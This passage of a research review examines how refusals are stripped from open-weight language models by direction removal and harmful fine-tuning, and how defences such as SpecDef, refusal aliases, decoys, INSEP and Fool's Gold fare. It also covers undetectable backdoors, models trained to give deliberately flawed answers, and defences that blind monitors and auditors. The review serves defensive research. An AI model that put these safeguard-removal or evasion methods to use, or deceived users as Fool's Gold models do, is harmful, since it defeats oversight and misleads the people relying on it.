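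The simplest direction-based method failed completely on Gemma-4-31B, which still refused 90% of the prompts. After the optimisation method, it refused 0.6%. Someone who had tried only the first method would have wrongly concluded that the model's refusals were very hard to remove.

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Mistral-Large appeared to resist the study's own direction-removal method, designed to stop refusals only in cybersecurity. Other available methods removed the model's refusals, but in every subject. A model can therefore resist selective removal of its refusals and still be vulnerable to methods that remove them generally.

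Young's results also bear on the dispute over whether refusal lies along one direction or several. If newer models spread refusal over several directions, removing several at once should work better than removing one. It did on Olmo-3.1-32B, which still refused 42% of prompts after a four-direction method, compared with 65% and 68% after two single-direction methods. But Qwen3.8-27B still refused 38% after the four-direction method and only 14% after the better of the single-direction methods. The methods differ in other ways too, so these comparisons can't settle how models represent refusal.

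Most of the differences in the table are uncertain, because each removal method involves chance and Young ran it only once on each of the larger models. Repeating the runs on the small Qwen pair changed a model's refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The optimisation method's 14.2-point difference between the two small models disappeared on the second run. Young used this variation to estimate the uncertainty for the larger models, under two assumptions about how the variation depends on the refusal rate. Only the OLMo increase after direction-based removal exceeded the estimated uncertainty under both assumptions.

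Some results also depend on the choice of prompts. The rise for Gemma after direction-based removal came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. The newer model refused those requests 49.3 points more often than the older one, but it refused requests from the four public sets 6.8 points less often. No humans checked the judge's labels, so the labels may contain errors that affect some models more than others.

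Even a reliable difference between generations would not show that safety training had improved, because the models in each pair also differ in architecture, size and training data. Both Gemma and both OLMo models, for example, rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which lets part of a removed direction back in. When Young corrected one method for this, the method removed more refusals from all four models, but most of the OLMo difference remained.

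An attacker could achieve more than these results show. Members of the public had already released altered versions of some of the same models, and several refused less often than Young's. The best altered version of Qwen3.8-27B in the study refused 14% of the prompts, while a public one refused 1.4%. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the model with the clearest sign of resistance, the figures were 10.8% and 0.7%. In both cases, the public version's average score on ability tests was within one point of the original model's.

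All five newer models came out at least a year after Arditi and colleagues published their finding, so the models' developers could have known about the refusal direction. It is unclear whether any of them tried to train it away.

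## Does an attacker need to understand the change?

Direction removal relies on a discovery about how models refuse, but fine-tuning can remove a safeguard without one. The attacker trains the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and the training procedure determines which weights change. If attackers don't have to find a safeguard to remove it, it matters little whether the developer's lack of understanding made the safeguard easier to find.

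### How training finds a safeguard

At each step, training compares the model's output with the desired one and calculates how strongly each weight affects the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per weight. Training then changes each weight in proportion to its number.

Suppose a model represents each request with two numbers, one for how harmful it looks and one for its length. It multiplies them by the weights (1, 0), adds the results, and refuses if the total is above 2. A harmful request at (3, 1) scores 3, so the model refuses it. An attacker trains the model to answer this request, which lowers its score. The first weight affects this request's score three times as strongly as the second, so training might lower the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.3. The weights become (0.1, −0.3) and the request scores 0. A different harmful request, at (4, 0), drops from 4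 to 0.4, so the model answers it too, although the attacker did not train on it.

The attacker never learned which weight caused the refusal. The calculation would be the same whether the weights came from a layer swap, a refusal-direction edit or ordinary safety training.

An early experiment shows how little an attacker needs to know about a model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo without seeing its weights. They uploaded training examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the only setting they controlled was the number of passes through the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model. For 330 harmful test instructions, the table gives the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 judge gave its worst harmfulness rating.

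| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8 | 80.0 |
| 10 examples of obedience, with no harmful content (best result) | 87.3 | 72.1 |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 31.8 | 16.1 |

The ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 to train on through OpenAI's service, and Llama needed only five updates to its weights. The last row concerns people who had no wish to remove anything. (The starting rates varied between 0% and 5.5% with the standing instructions used in each test.)

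A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can weaken an attack by adding safety examples to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals into the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Nobody can make people who have downloaded the weights add these examples.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) suggests why fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned, the gradients were largest on the first few tokens of each answer, whether the data was harmful or harmless. Those tokens also strongly influence whether the answer is a refusal, so large changes there can disturb refusals by accident.

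### Tests on newer models

Later models have the same weakness as the 2023 models. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. Six train the model on harmful data, two train it on harmless data, and one perturbs its internal representations while it answers.

For each model and kind of tampering, an automated search tried 40 configurations. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. This limit excludes models that comply with harmful requests but have lost so much capability that they are of little use to an attacker. Without it, one search left Qwen3-8B highly compliant but cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

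Each answer to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Average scores for the six kinds of harmful training were between 0.76 and 0.84. The most effective kind, which adds jailbreak-style prompts to the training data, worked best for 14 models, but its average was only 0.02 higher than that of plain fine-tuning on harmful examples. An attacker could therefore have picked one of the six with little thought and still got results close to the best.

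Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. One defence, ReFAT, simulates direction removal during training, so its developers worked from a known mechanism. Another, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning and does not require developers to know how refusal works. Neither kept the worst score below 0.74. TAR's worst score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18 before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the original. ReFAT was aimed at a different attack, so these results do not cleanly compare understood and opaque safeguards.

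Some defences helped against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, then tuned a defence called Booster against it. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. The same kind of attack at full strength scored at least 0.82 against every defence in that experiment, tuned or not. So these defences might protect someone whose data contains a few bad examples, but they would barely slow a deliberate attacker.

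Larger models were not protected either. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version. The larger models went through fewer tests, so the difference between sizes is less certain than the finding that safeguards failed in both.

### What the attacker gets

The danger from a model that no longer refuses requests is limited by what the model knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that danger by multiplying the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to hazardous knowledge by the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after someone removes the safeguards.

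In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the model with one billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from typically under 5% to up to 95%, in some cases after fine-tuning on just 51 harmful examples. At 95% compliance, the product of accuracy and compliance would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest, whereas most of the original models stayed below 0.05. The gap between the original and modified models therefore widens with size mainly because larger models are more accurate. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen2.5 family.

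These figures are rough estimates of danger. Part of the smallest model's score comes from lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice. The product is also a good estimate only if a model handles dangerous requests as competently as it answers harmless exam questions. If it handles the dangerous requests less well, the gap is smaller than it looks.

OpenAI tested a much better-funded attack before it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs instead of showing it answers to copy. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe prompts reduced its refusal rate to nearly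 0% and preserved its performance on general benchmarks.

Then they tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, much of the improvement came from removing refusals and training the model to browse the web. On one long-form test, the released model had scored zero because it always refused, and the altered model beat the human experts' baseline. But it beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of the company's biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the rest. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

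The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original model had never refused those tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The contrast between the two subjects suggests that removing a safeguard is much easier than adding a missing ability.

OpenAI used these results to justify the release, since the altered model added only slightly to what other open-weight models could already do. That reasoning applies to the models of mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training sets were small and they did not add back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. But they did not fine-tune the rival models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

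Reinforcement learning does not always weaken safety. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that it largely preserved alignment when it rewarded correct answers on checkable tasks, while training on example answers changed some safety-related behaviours. OpenAI's experiment rewarded compliance itself, so the results probably differ because of what the training favours.

### Why is so little training enough?

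If refusal training adds only a small switch to a largely unchanged model, a little fine-tuning could be enough to undo it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call such an addition a wrapper and study it in small models whose abilities they could specify exactly.

In one experiment, researchers built a model that counted how often one letter occurred in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the second letter always occurred a fixed number of times more than the first. If that number is 3, the model can get those examples right by counting the old letter and adding 3. If the old letter is a and the new one is b, this gives the correct answer for a string with two a's and five b's, but for a string with two a's and one b it gives 5 instead of 1. The "add 3"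 step is the wrapper, and the model can still count the old letter.

Jain and colleagues found that such wrappers often occupied only a small part of the model. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original kind of data, could restore the old ability. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories. However, they had put the shortcut in the data on purpose, and refusing a request is more complicated than adding a constant. The wrapper account fits the safety-gap results, where removing refusals left accuracy almost unchanged, but it remains an analogy for large chat models.

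The account may also apply in reverse. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that models which lost safety during ordinary fine-tuning kept much of the underlying structure of their response to harmful content. This suggests that the training had displaced their safety behaviour rather than erased it. Lee and colleagues' repairs also suggest this, since they restored refusals by removing part of a harmful weight change. However, *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four models and found that the one best at restoring safety also made the models less useful.

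The wrapper idea explains why refusals are easy to remove, but not why fine-tuning on harmless data would remove them. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) suggests that the order of training is the cause. Early training is long and establishes behavior strongly, while later safety training changes that behavior only slightly. Further fine-tuning then tends to move the model back toward its earlier behavior.

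They tested this by defining a reversion direction that points from the safety-trained model's activations back toward its earlier behaviour. As they fine-tuned the model on harmless data, they measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the shift in the model's activations. The similarity was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by the twentieth. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near zero, and all 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions.

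Poppi and Lukas then blocked movement along the reversion direction during training. After 100 steps, the similarity was −0.21 instead of 0.65, and harmfulness was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss on the task the model was learning. This is better evidence than the similarity alone because it shows that movement along the direction contributed to the harm. They do not claim that it is the only direction involved in safety. Blocking movement along it requires control of the fine-tuning, so it could help a careful user but would not constrain an attacker, who can leave the block out.

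If the order of training is what matters, safety learned early should last longer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides some support for this. Its models learned better behaviour during pretraining, the long first phase, and the experimenters later fine-tuned them on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models did not revert to how they had behaved at the end of pretraining. But this fine-tuning was harmless, so the result does not show that safety learned early would survive an attacker who trains directly against it.

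### Can a developer make harmful training too slow?

Another explanation is curvature, or how sharply a model's error changes as its weights move. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* found that, in a small language model, curvature played a larger part in undoing fine-tuning when the fine-tuning data was more narrowly concentrated. Developers can also change the curvature on purpose. Where curvature is high, training has to take tiny steps because larger ones overshoot.

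*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecDef, a protection based on this principle. Take a layer that multiplies its input by 3. SpecDef would replace it with a layer that multiplies by 3,000, followed by one that multiplies by 0.001. The output is unchanged. But adding 0.001 to the second multiplier doubles the output, whereas adding 0.001 to the original 3 would change it by only 0.03%. An attacker has to choose between training steps that wreck the model and steps so small that they are lost to rounding.

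In a real model, the multipliers are the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs along different directions. SpecDef enlarges the biggest ones in selected layers and adds layers that compensate. Rosati and colleagues compared it with ten earlier defences on versions of Llama 3.1 8B designed to lack hazardous biological knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning overcame all ten once they varied the size of the training steps. With strong enough settings, SpecDef made the model break down at every step size they tried. At those settings, the model's benchmark scores before the attack stayed within about one point of the original's.

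An attacker who knows about the trick can undo it. In the toy example, multiplying 3,000 by 0.001 gives back the original 3. A developer might try to disguise the compensating layers, but Rosati and colleagues prove that this would not be enough. Suppose the model has *n* layers and the largest singular value in any of them is *M*. By adding at most (*k* − 1) · *n* simple layers, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

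M^(1/k)

without changing what the model computes. If *M* is 1,000,000 and *k* is 3, the result is 100, because 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000. Each original layer becomes three gentler ones, and training can proceed again.

The theorem favours the attacker because the added cost grows much more slowly than the protection. In a test with one protected layer, one extra layer was enough to defeat a multiplier of 100,000, two were enough for a million, and three for a billion. Undoing the protection was more expensive when SpecDef covered every layer of a model with 360 million weights:

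| Multiplier used by the defender | Increase in model size needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | about 10 times |

These increases come on top of SpecDef's additions, which already roughly doubled the model's size. With the largest multiplier, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A tenfold increase would be a nuisance for someone attacking a small model but a serious expense for someone attacking a very large one.

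The proof assumes that inputs are limited in size and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices do not greatly amplify differences. It extends to common architectures under further technical conditions. Under such assumptions, a related theorem shows that a developer can slow training without limit only by changing the weight matrices, and the attacker can reverse those changes. The attacker must also know how to restructure the model and have the resources for the larger version. The result does not apply to protections that work differently, such as never teaching the model the dangerous knowledge.

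Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing training can guard against accidents and unskilled attackers, but not determined ones. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people download open weights.

### What does understanding save an attacker?

SpecDef is the only case here in which an attack's success depended on what the attacker knew. But its developers understood it completely and could write down both the protection and how to reverse it, so its vulnerability cannot have come from a lack of understanding on their part.

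For ordinary refusals, understanding the mechanism mostly lets an attacker remove them with less computation and less damage to the model's other abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards from the same models by fine-tuning, which requires less understanding, and by direction removal. Direction removal needed no training, and the altered models answered harmless trivia questions about as well as the originals. A judge typically rated the fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the loss was smaller in larger models. However, the researchers were able to run fine-tuning, but not direction removal, on the 405-billion-weight model.

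The evidence on what an attack requires is otherwise patchy, because each study measures something different. Qi and colleagues reported a price in cents, Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget of up to millions of dollars for a far more ambitious goal, and Rosati and colleagues counted added weights. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each attack, so their worst-case scores include a search that a casual attacker might skip. They also cite Casper and colleagues' finding that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

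These results weaken the premise that a safeguard is vulnerable because its developers cannot explain it. Fine-tuning defeated both ordinary refusal training, which nobody fully understands, and defences built around a known mechanism. An attacker's understanding seems to affect how much effort an attack takes more often than whether it succeeds. A direct test would fine-tune two equally safe models, one protected by a change its developers can explain and the other by a change they cannot, and compare how much training each withstands. None of these studies did that or fine-tuned a layer-swapped model.

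## Does hiding the mechanism protect it?

Some developers deliberately make a safeguard hard to read, hoping that outsiders won't be able to find and remove it. If safeguards are weak only because their developers don't understand the mechanism, this should work, because these developers know exactly what they have hidden and only outsiders don't.

### What could serve as a key?

Cryptographers judge such schemes by Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. For example, an encrypted message should stay unreadable to someone who has the encryption program but not the password. A leaked key is also easy to replace without redesigning the system.

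A published model has no obvious place to keep a secret key. If its safety depends on a secret prompt, whoever runs the model can read the prompt or leave it out. If the secret is in the weights, everyone who downloads them has it, although they may not recognise it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied how well a model's weights can conceal a secret. An attacker trains a model to misbehave on inputs that satisfy a secret rule, and a defender with the weights tries to work out the rule. Kaneko proves that if the rule enters training only through the labels on the examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain an equally accurate copy of the rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, installation and reconstruction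 succeeded together when the secret was a position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

A developer who hides a safeguard is in the same position as Kaneko's attacker. Outsiders can label as many examples as they like by noting which requests the model refuses, so ordinary safety training is unlikely to give the developer a cryptographic secret. The proof does not rule out other methods, such as writing the secret directly into the weights or choosing the random numbers used in training.

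The defences that researchers proposed in 2026 depend in practice on keeping the original, unprotected model secret rather than on hiding the mechanism. An outsider who has the original can remove its refusals by ordinary methods and ignore the protected version. Secrecy is a weak safeguard here, because the developer cannot replace the original after a leak, and an attacker who lacks it may still find another way around the protection.

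### Disguising the refusal signal

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, moves the refusal signal to random directions, or aliases. With a single refusal direction *r* and alias *a*, each edited matrix *W* becomes

W′ = W + (a − r) rᵀW

Suppose *r* is (1, 0, 0) and *a* is (0, 0, 1). An output of (3, 5, 0) then becomes (0, 5, 3). A second set of edits makes the later layers respond to the third number as they used to respond to the first.

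Deleting the first number now achieves nothing, but anyone who compares harmful and harmless requests on the released model will see that the third number differs between them. Real aliases are messier, since Truong edits every layer of Llama 3 8B from layer 9 onwards, but the model still needs the signal somewhere to refuse.

The table gives Truong's results. The refusal score is not a percentage. It rises as a model becomes more inclined to refuse.

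| | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal score before direction removal | 10.03 | 7.12 |
| After removal, unprotected | 5.69 | −16.01 |
| After removal, with aliases | 7.85 | −1.31 |
| Maths accuracy, unprotected | 70.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths accuracy, with aliases | 68.8% | 33.6% |

The aliases added 2.16 points on Llama, but the attack was weak there, since the unprotected model kept more than half of its score. On Gemma they added 14.70 points, but the score stayed negative and the model lost two-fifths of its maths accuracy. Truong tested only one removal method.

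In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later compared aliases with their own defence. On Qwen2.5 7B, aliases kept harm low under all five attacks, but only 54% of the model's responses were coherent and it refused a third of harmless requests. When asked how to make a realistic replica of a document for a prank, one protected model produced a string of document headings. Some of the apparent safety therefore came from the model no longer working properly. Results also varied widely between training runs.

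### Misleading the attacker's estimate

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a stronger decoy signal, much as decoys can hide the subject of a knowledge edit. The method repurposes a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model, so that each responds to the refusal signal by writing a large signal at right angles to it.

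Suppose harmful requests have the activation (3, 1, 0) and harmless ones (1, 1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0, 0). A decoy neuron adds twice the square of the first coordinate to the third. The activations become (3, 1, 18) and (1, 1, 2), and the difference becomes (2, 0, 16). An attacker's estimate of the refusal direction now points mostly along the third coordinate, which plays no part in refusal.

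Decoys gave Llama 3 8B little protection from direction removal until Muhamed and colleagues trained them against a simulated attack. Direction removal succeeded on 85.1% of harmful requests to the unprotected model, 72.3% with decoys pointing in random directions, and 1.8% with the trained decoys. One training run took about two minutes.

They apply Kerckhoffs's principle in part. Their attacker knows that the model contains decoys but doesn't have the original weights and does no fine-tuning. Against Heretic, a tool that automatically searches for effective weight edits, the decoys cut the highest success rate in 200 trials from 88.7% to 18%. An adaptive attacker did far better by estimating the direction again after each removal, reaching 65% within eight rounds. (That test used a version with more varied decoys, so the two figures don't describe the same model under a stronger attack.)

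Repeated estimation also weakened the defences that need full training. The best of them, RepBend, let through 58% in the adaptive test but only 1.3% against Heretic, where it did much better than the decoys. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal over many weights, whereas a calculated edit is easier to locate. If so, the decoys are vulnerable because they are compact, even though their developers understand them very well.

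Adding more decoys protects better against attacks that remove many directions but worse against attacks that remove only one, so the developer has to guess which attack to expect. If *k* independent decoys equally share a fixed total strength *B*, each has strength B/√k, so a total of 4 gives one decoy of strength 4 or four of strength 2. Going from one group of decoys to four raised the success rate of removing a single direction from 10% to 27% and lowered that of removing 16 directions from 5% to 2%.

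Attackers also failed to undo the edit by looking for the altered neurons, because their search relied on the estimated refusal direction, which the decoys had already corrupted. Simply rotating the refusal direction was less effective. When Muhamed and colleagues tried this, attackers who measured the direction again succeeded 68% of the time.

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) corrupts the signal at the layer where attackers usually measure it and restores the correct computation at the next layer. Across four models, the lowest refusal rate that Heretic could reach rose on average from 16.25% to 71.75%. The defense remains weak mainly against attacks that estimate one direction for the whole model.

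### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

INSEP tries to leave the attacker with nothing to measure. It trains a low-rank adapter to reduce the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the direction that joins their averages:

d = (difference between the averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the averages are 3 and 1 and each group has a variance of 0.5, then d is 4. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 1.9, d falls to 0.04. At every step, the procedure picks the prompts that are still easiest to separate and recomputes the direction. Other parts of the training objective keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

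Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences under five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth begins the model's answer with compliant text. The overall score multiplies safety (1 minus harm, which is scored from 0 to 1) by the worst of three measures of answer quality and by the share of general knowledge the model kept. Latent adversarial training (LAT) and representation rerouting (RR) are general safety methods that don't specifically target direction removal.

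| Defence | Average harm | Harm under its worst attack | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| LAT | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| RR | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

(The figures are averages over the models, and the overall score for aliases covers seven of the eight.)

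INSEP had the highest overall score on every model. Its developers ran the comparison, using the rivals' published default settings. When Brugere and colleagues tuned rivals on Qwen2.5 7B, most improved, but none matched INSEP's score. The comparison doesn't include decoy directions, which appeared after the tests, or attackers who search for a new direction on the protected model.

A small change to the attack weakened INSEP, a defence that trains on activations at the last token of the prompt. When attackers could choose among the last five tokens, worst-case harm on Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the unprotected model. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced worst-case harm to 0.13.

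Fine-tuning, which doesn't need to find the refusal direction, bypassed the defence. After 100 steps of harmful training, the INSEP version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.72 for harm, compared with 0.73 for the unprotected model. None of the other six defences did noticeably better.

### Falsifying what the attacker gets

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) accepts that outsiders will remove refusal and changes what the model produces afterwards. The training repeatedly simulates removing the refusal direction and teaches the altered model to give fluent answers with a critical detail wrong. It also teaches the unaltered model to keep refusing and to answer harmless requests as before.

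A control experiment with a harmless marker phrase showed that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it has been attacked. Models trained under simulated removal produced the phrase in 0.55% of responses before a real removal and 99.98% after it. Models with ordinary training produced it in 78.31% of responses before removal and 0.14% after.

Russinovich then protected eight models against requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the criteria set in advance. After the models' refusals were removed, an automated judge found that 51% to 90% of their answers contained a fatal flaw that would keep the procedure from working. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for unprotected models under attack. A specialist's audit suggests that the true increase is about half as large.

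Fool's Gold holds up better after disclosure than a defense that depends on secrecy, because an attacker who knows about it still has to work out which answers are wrong. With some models, though, an attacker can recover much of the correct information by combining answers. Using 64 answers to each request, Russinovich reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8% of the test prompts on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B, with 24 prompts for each model.

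Further training helped an attacker only if it added new information. Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3-14B on harmless material made its answers vaguer, so fatal flaws became rarer but the share of critical details it stated correctly stayed at 16%. Fine-tuning on another model's unchecked answers to hazardous requests raised that share to 38%. The unprotected model got 53% right after it was attacked.

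One objection to building a model to deceive rather than refuse is that the procedures it gives may hurt someone even when they fail. In one audit, errors made 6.9% of the checked answers from protected models potentially more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from unprotected models.

The false answers could also reach people who never attacked the model. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found over 8,600 models with altered safety behaviour on public sites, with tens of millions of downloads. Someone who downloads such a copy may not know that its answers are unreliable. Even before any attack, the protected gpt-oss-20b was also about five percentage points more likely than the original to give specific wrong values on harmless laboratory questions.

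Russinovich compares the method to honeypots, fake systems that security teams set up to mislead intruders. A honeypot's owner keeps control of it, but the developer of a published model can't see who is using it or withdraw the false answers. A malicious developer could also use the same training to plant deception that appears only under chosen conditions. Russinovich acknowledges these risks, has released none of the protected models, and concludes that safe deployment would need better supervision of the false answers and clear warnings to users.

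### Can a change be undetectable?

Cryptography offers a much stronger form of hiding. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

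In their strongest results, the company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which look random but contain a pattern that the key exploits. The bank can inspect the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell the model from an honestly trained one if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers assume. One proof uses lattice problems, and the other uses the problem of finding a faint planted pattern in random data.

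This method meets Kerckhoffs's standard, since everything except the key can be public. It is not yet a usable safeguard. The proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, one built on random features and the other a network with a single hidden layer, and nobody has extended them to the training of a large language model. The developer must also control the random numbers from the start, so they couldn't add the method to a finished model.

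A backdoor can stay hidden because it does nothing until someone with the key triggers it, but a safeguard has to produce a refusal whenever anyone makes a harmful request. Each refusal gives an outsider another example to study. A developer could try to hide the mechanism that produces the refusals while leaving the refusals visible, but these proofs don't cover that.

Even an undetectable safeguard might not survive fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a different kind of backdoor, based on digital signatures, can survive further training. But it is hidden only from people who can query the model without reading its weights. They leave open whether backdoors hidden from full inspection can be made to survive as well. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a secret rule from removing the behaviour it controls, and an attacker who wants a compliant model only has to remove the behaviour.

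### What do auditors lose?

Auditors and monitors often read the same activations as attackers, so a defence that hides information from attackers may hide it from them too. Brugere and colleagues measured how often a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one in Llama 3.2 1B, along the direction an attacker would estimate. After INSEP training, the rate fell from 99.7% to 48.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a monitor built on that direction would have stopped working.

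A better classifier still separated the two groups 99.9% of the time, but removing the direction it used did not restore harmful answers, and harm stayed at 0.04. An auditor can still use this direction, because auditing only requires a signal that correlates with harmful requests. An attacker needs a signal that the model relies on to refuse, and in this case the defence had removed it.

But an auditor learns less from that signal. The classifier's direction already separated the requests at the first layer of the original model, before any processing related to refusal, so it seems to track what the prompt is about. A monitor could use it to flag a harmful request, but not to check whether the model is about to refuse.

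Decoys create a different problem, because they give a clear but wrong reading. After Muhamed and colleagues added decoys, the direction they measured was almost perpendicular to the original refusal direction in some layers of three models. A later developer who tried to strengthen refusal with the edits of Abu Shairah or Chhabra and colleagues might strengthen the decoy instead.

Fool's Gold could mislead people who test for dangerous capabilities. An outside tester who removed a protected model's refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, might underestimate the knowledge that remains in its weights. Some checks would have the opposite problem and miss the falsification. Falsified answers lost no credit on one benchmark that scores whether an answer contains the expected content.

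The deception leaves traces inside the model. A classifier trained on labelled answers from the attacked Qwen3-14B ranked a flawed answer as more likely to be flawed than a sound one 96.9% of the time. Such a classifier could help an auditor detect the defence, but an attacker could also use it to discard flawed answers. This filtering discarded seven-eighths of the answers and could not supply correct details that the model never produced.

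A developer could confidentially give trusted auditors the original model or a description of the hidden parts. That would not help independent researchers or people who build on the published weights. It would also mean that more people know the secret.

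## Does understanding the mechanism help defenders more than attackers?

Hiding how a safeguard works hinders auditors as well as attackers. Developers could instead study mechanisms and publish what they find, which makes sense if defenders gain more from the knowledge than attackers do. Hobbhahn (2022) argued in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* that defenders usually do gain more.

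Hobbhahn worried that interpretability research might do more to make AI systems powerful than to make them safe. That argument was not about people who strip safeguards from published models, so each step needs checking before anyone applies it to open weights.

### Hobbhahn's six reasons

The argument starts from an analogy with biosecurity. Making a virus more dangerous in order to prepare a vaccine creates a definite danger, and the vaccine may never work. Better ventilation, by contrast, protects people without giving anyone a new weapon. Hobbhahn gives six reasons for thinking interpretability is more like ventilation.

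One argument that understanding favors defenders is that a new tool helps safety immediately. If it reveals that a model is dangerous, the developer can switch the model off, whereas someone who wants a more capable model still has to turn the insight into an improvement. This argument doesn't carry over well to published weights. Once Arditi and colleagues had described the refusal direction, attackers could remove it without inventing anything further. Hobbhahn acknowledges that a very good understanding of one specific phenomenon, unlike a general method, may give defenders almost no advantage. The refusal direction is such a phenomenon.

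Interpretability research also doesn't require creating new capabilities, because researchers can work on small, harmless models. Attackers can practise on small models too, so this gives neither side an edge. Early access does favour the defender. Hobbhahn points out that researchers can examine a model during training, before deployment, and until release only the developer has the weights.

Understanding the mechanism also helps because lessons from one kind of network often apply to others. This helps attackers as well as defenders, since an attacker can compute a refusal direction for each new model.

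Hobbhahn is less confident about speed. Nobody can interpret a network before it exists, but automated tools might eventually let developers notice dangerous mechanisms as they form during training. With an open-weight model, the developer would have to notice them before release.

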